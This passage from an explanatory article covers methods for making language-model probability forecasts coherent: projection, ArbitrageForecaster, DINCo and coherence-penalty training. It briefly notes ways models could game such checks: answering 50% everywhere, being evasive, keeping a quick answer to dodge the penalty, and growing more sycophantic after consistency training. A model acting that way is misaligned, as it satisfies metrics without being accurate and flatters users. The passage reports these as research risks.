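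The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error of each answer. If the bill fails, the equal-weight repair reduces the quick answer's squared error from 0.36 to 0.20 but raises the slow answer's from 0.09 to 0.20. Someone who needed only the slow answer would then have been better off without the repair.

The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. Changing both answers, 10% and 18%, to 14% lowers the total by only 0.0032 if the bill doesn't pass. The proof above also doesn't work with a conditional question, such as whether a court will block the law if it passes. The product rule multiplies probabilities, so the coherent sets form a curved surface. A builder can avoid this by asking for the chance that both events happen and calculating the conditional probability afterwards.

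*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tests projection on 206 sets of linked statements, without first training the model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases.

The second result doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls. If a model assigns a true statement a probability of 55% in one wording and 30% in another, projection moves both to 42.5%. The total squared error falls from 0.69 to 0.66, but the model now has two wrong answers instead of one. The paper attributes the loss to cases like this, where forcing paraphrases to agree pulls an estimate near 50% further from the truth.

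### Generating linked questions to correct an answer

A system can also create linked questions to correct a single forecast. ArbitrageForecaster, by Paleka and colleagues, does this in three steps.

1. It takes a question and generates others that are logically linked to it, such as its negation.
2. It asks the underlying model each question separately.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that an arbitrageur would use to make the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

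The method can also run on its own output. With negation, each extra round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take up to 16 forecasts for one answer.

The researchers tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini. More rounds made the answers more consistent on the checks the method targeted. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for the rule that an event's probability must equal the weighted average of its probabilities with and without a second event. Targeting negation and paraphrases together improved both. But the method didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

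The method doesn't guarantee consistency, even on a check it targets. Suppose a model assigns 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. For the original question, the method compares the 50% with the 60% and returns about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it compares the 60% with the 70% and returns about 65%. The two answers are still ten points apart because the method corrected each one against a different paraphrase.

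The limits of the projection theorem help explain why accuracy didn't improve. A repair lowers the total error across a set of answers, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of them. If the model answers the original question more accurately than the awkward negation the system generated, the repair may worsen the answer that ArbitrageForecaster keeps while improving the one it discards. A model could also pass all three targeted checks by always answering 50%.

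Yuan and colleagues had more success by training their method to repair forecasts using the outcomes of resolved ForecastBench questions. They also gave it the reasoning behind the original forecasts. On later questions, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the squared error on negations fell by 89%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%.

That difference matters for unequal budgets because the reasoning might show whether the slow answer rests on a relevant precedent or on a one-sided argument, which the numbers 60% and 30% don't. The study didn't vary the budget, so it is still unknown whether such a method would learn to trust slow answers more.

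### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

When a question has many possible answers, a model may be highly confident in several that can't all be right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this inconsistency to detect overconfidence. They suspect that a model which knows little about a topic is suggestible, so that merely reading a claim makes it more confident the claim is true.

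Their method, DINCo, has the model generate rival answers, called distractors, and judge each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

normalized confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ max(1, total confidence in all the answers)

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the first lawsuit against the health law will come in Texas, 60% for Florida and 20% for Ohio. The total is 160%, so DINCo lowers the confidence in Texas to 80 ÷ 160 = 50%. If the total is below 100%, the confidence stays the same, because the list may have missed the right answer. A second, smaller model gives less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. DINCo then averages the normalized confidence with the share of sampled answers that match the main answer.

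The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions. Methods that rely on distractors or samples use ten in total, and DINCo uses five of each. The first row is the probability of "Yes" when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.547 |
| Several guesses rated in one response | 0.341 | 0.338 |
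| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.220 |
| Normalized confidence | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| DINCo | 0.097 | 0.089 |

DINCo also improved AUROC over confidence in the answer alone, from 0.817 to 0.879 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.644 to 0.786 for GPT-4.1. Even agreement among 100 samples didn't match DINCo for Qwen3-8B. A version for models that don't provide token probabilities was weaker. With GPT-4.1, that version had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605, below the 0.750 for agreement among samples.

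Dividing each confidence by the total assumes that suggestibility inflates the confidence in every rival by the same factor, which may not hold when the budgets differ. Suppose the model reasons at length about Texas and gives an accurate 50%, but gives quick, inflated answers of 60% for Florida and 20% for Ohio. The total is 130%, so the division lowers Texas from 50% to 38%. All the rivals should therefore get the same budget.

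### Going back to the model

If the model found a reason during its slow reasoning that it missed in its quick answer, arithmetic can't add that reason, and the director needs a new answer to the quick question. She could ask both questions in one request, or ask the quick question again and show the model its slow answer.

Asking the questions together removed nearly all the contradictions in two of the experiments described earlier, but in one of them the forecasts became slightly less accurate. It also means that contradictions can no longer serve as a warning sign. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model that sees all the options can make its probabilities add up by simple arithmetic, whether or not it knows anything about them. In their table of results for Qwen3-8B, rating several guesses in one response was the worst calibrated method. To get consistent answers and keep the warning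 sign, a builder could first ask the questions separately, note how far apart the answers are, and then ask them together.

No experiment seems to have tested including a slow answer in a quick query, but two studies tested something similar. Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the related estimates and reasoning while it revised forecasts one at a time. Accuracy improved, but most of the contradictions remained. Andrews and Sarkar found that stray numbers in the prompt made answers less coherent, and that relevant information did too. Adding a news headline about the company to every question raised incoherence substantially, perhaps because the model interpreted the headline differently each time.

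These results suggest passing on the slow reasoning along with its number, labelling which question it answers, and projecting the new answers afterwards. If the director pastes in only "70%", the model may drift towards 70% for the bill passing, even though 70% was the bill's chance of failing. If the slow answer was wrong, the new quick answer will probably repeat the mistake. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and the builder shouldn't average them as if their errors were independent.

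For an event and its negation, the director doesn't need to ask the model anything more. If the slow answer of 70% is the better one, the director can subtract it from 100% to get 30% for the other question.

### Training on groups of related questions

None of these repairs changes the model itself. Ordinary training rewards each answer on its own, so it never directly penalizes contradictions between answers. *Position* proposes scoring groups of related answers as well as individual ones. Developers could rule out inconsistent models, add a penalty for inconsistency to the usual training objective, or pull the model towards the nearest consistent behaviour. The paper argues for this approach but doesn't test it.

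*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing probabilities by the arbitrage profit they allow, which Andrews and Sarkar later measured. This penalty doesn't depend on outcomes, so training could use unresolved questions. It also covers every consequence of the probability rules for the questions asked, whereas a negation check covers only one.

Coherence is a poor goal by itself, because a model can avoid contradictions by being evasive or by being certain of one absurd outcome. Both papers therefore recommend combining coherence with other training signals. *Position* also cites an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user).

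Evidence on training is still limited. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, training with an arbitrage penalty alongside a Brier score removed the incoherence and raised accuracy on facts to 84.8%, higher than a control model's.

Training on outcomes alone can also improve coherence, though unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. On the checks by Paleka and colleagues, its arbitrage violations were 15% lower overall than the original model's. Violations of the rule for two events both happening fell by 75%, but negation violations, the simplest kind of contradiction, rose by 46%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss that increase.

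Another method, from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), has a model answer equivalent versions of a question many times, pools the answers, and rewards each response that matches the most common one. This teaches the model to give the same answer to every version, even when that answer is wrong. If most of the pool came from quick attempts, a wrong quick answer could be the most common, and a correct slow answer would then not be rewarded.

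Unequal budgets create another problem for any such penalty. As derived earlier, even sound quick and slow answers will often contradict each other, and the penalty is zero only when they agree. The quick answer can't take into account what the reasoning will find, so the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stick with its quick answer after reasoning. Andrews recommends testing coherence within one assigned role, since a model playing two roles needn't hold the same beliefs in both. The same logic suggests applying the penalty only among answers with equal budgets. Between budgets, developers could instead penalize predictable changes. The training targets in *CALIBER* would already discourage such changes if a model learned the targets perfectly.

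### Choosing a repair

A builder can go down this table from the top, since more than one row may apply.

| Situation | Repair |
|---|---|
| There are enough past outcomes at each budget | Recalibrate each budget separately, before any other repair |
| Repeated answers to the same question vary a lot | Average several attempts at each budget |
| The slow reasoning found something that the quick answer missed | Ask the quick question again with that reasoning, or ask both together |
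| Several rival answers total more than 100% at the same budget | Divide each by the total |
| Both budgets have a record on the same questions | Project with weights based on their Brier scores, ignoring the quick answer if its weight is near zero |
| Neither budget has a record | Project with equal weights |
| The same contradictions keep returning and the developer can retrain the model | Train on groups of questions, with outcomes as well as a coherence penalty |
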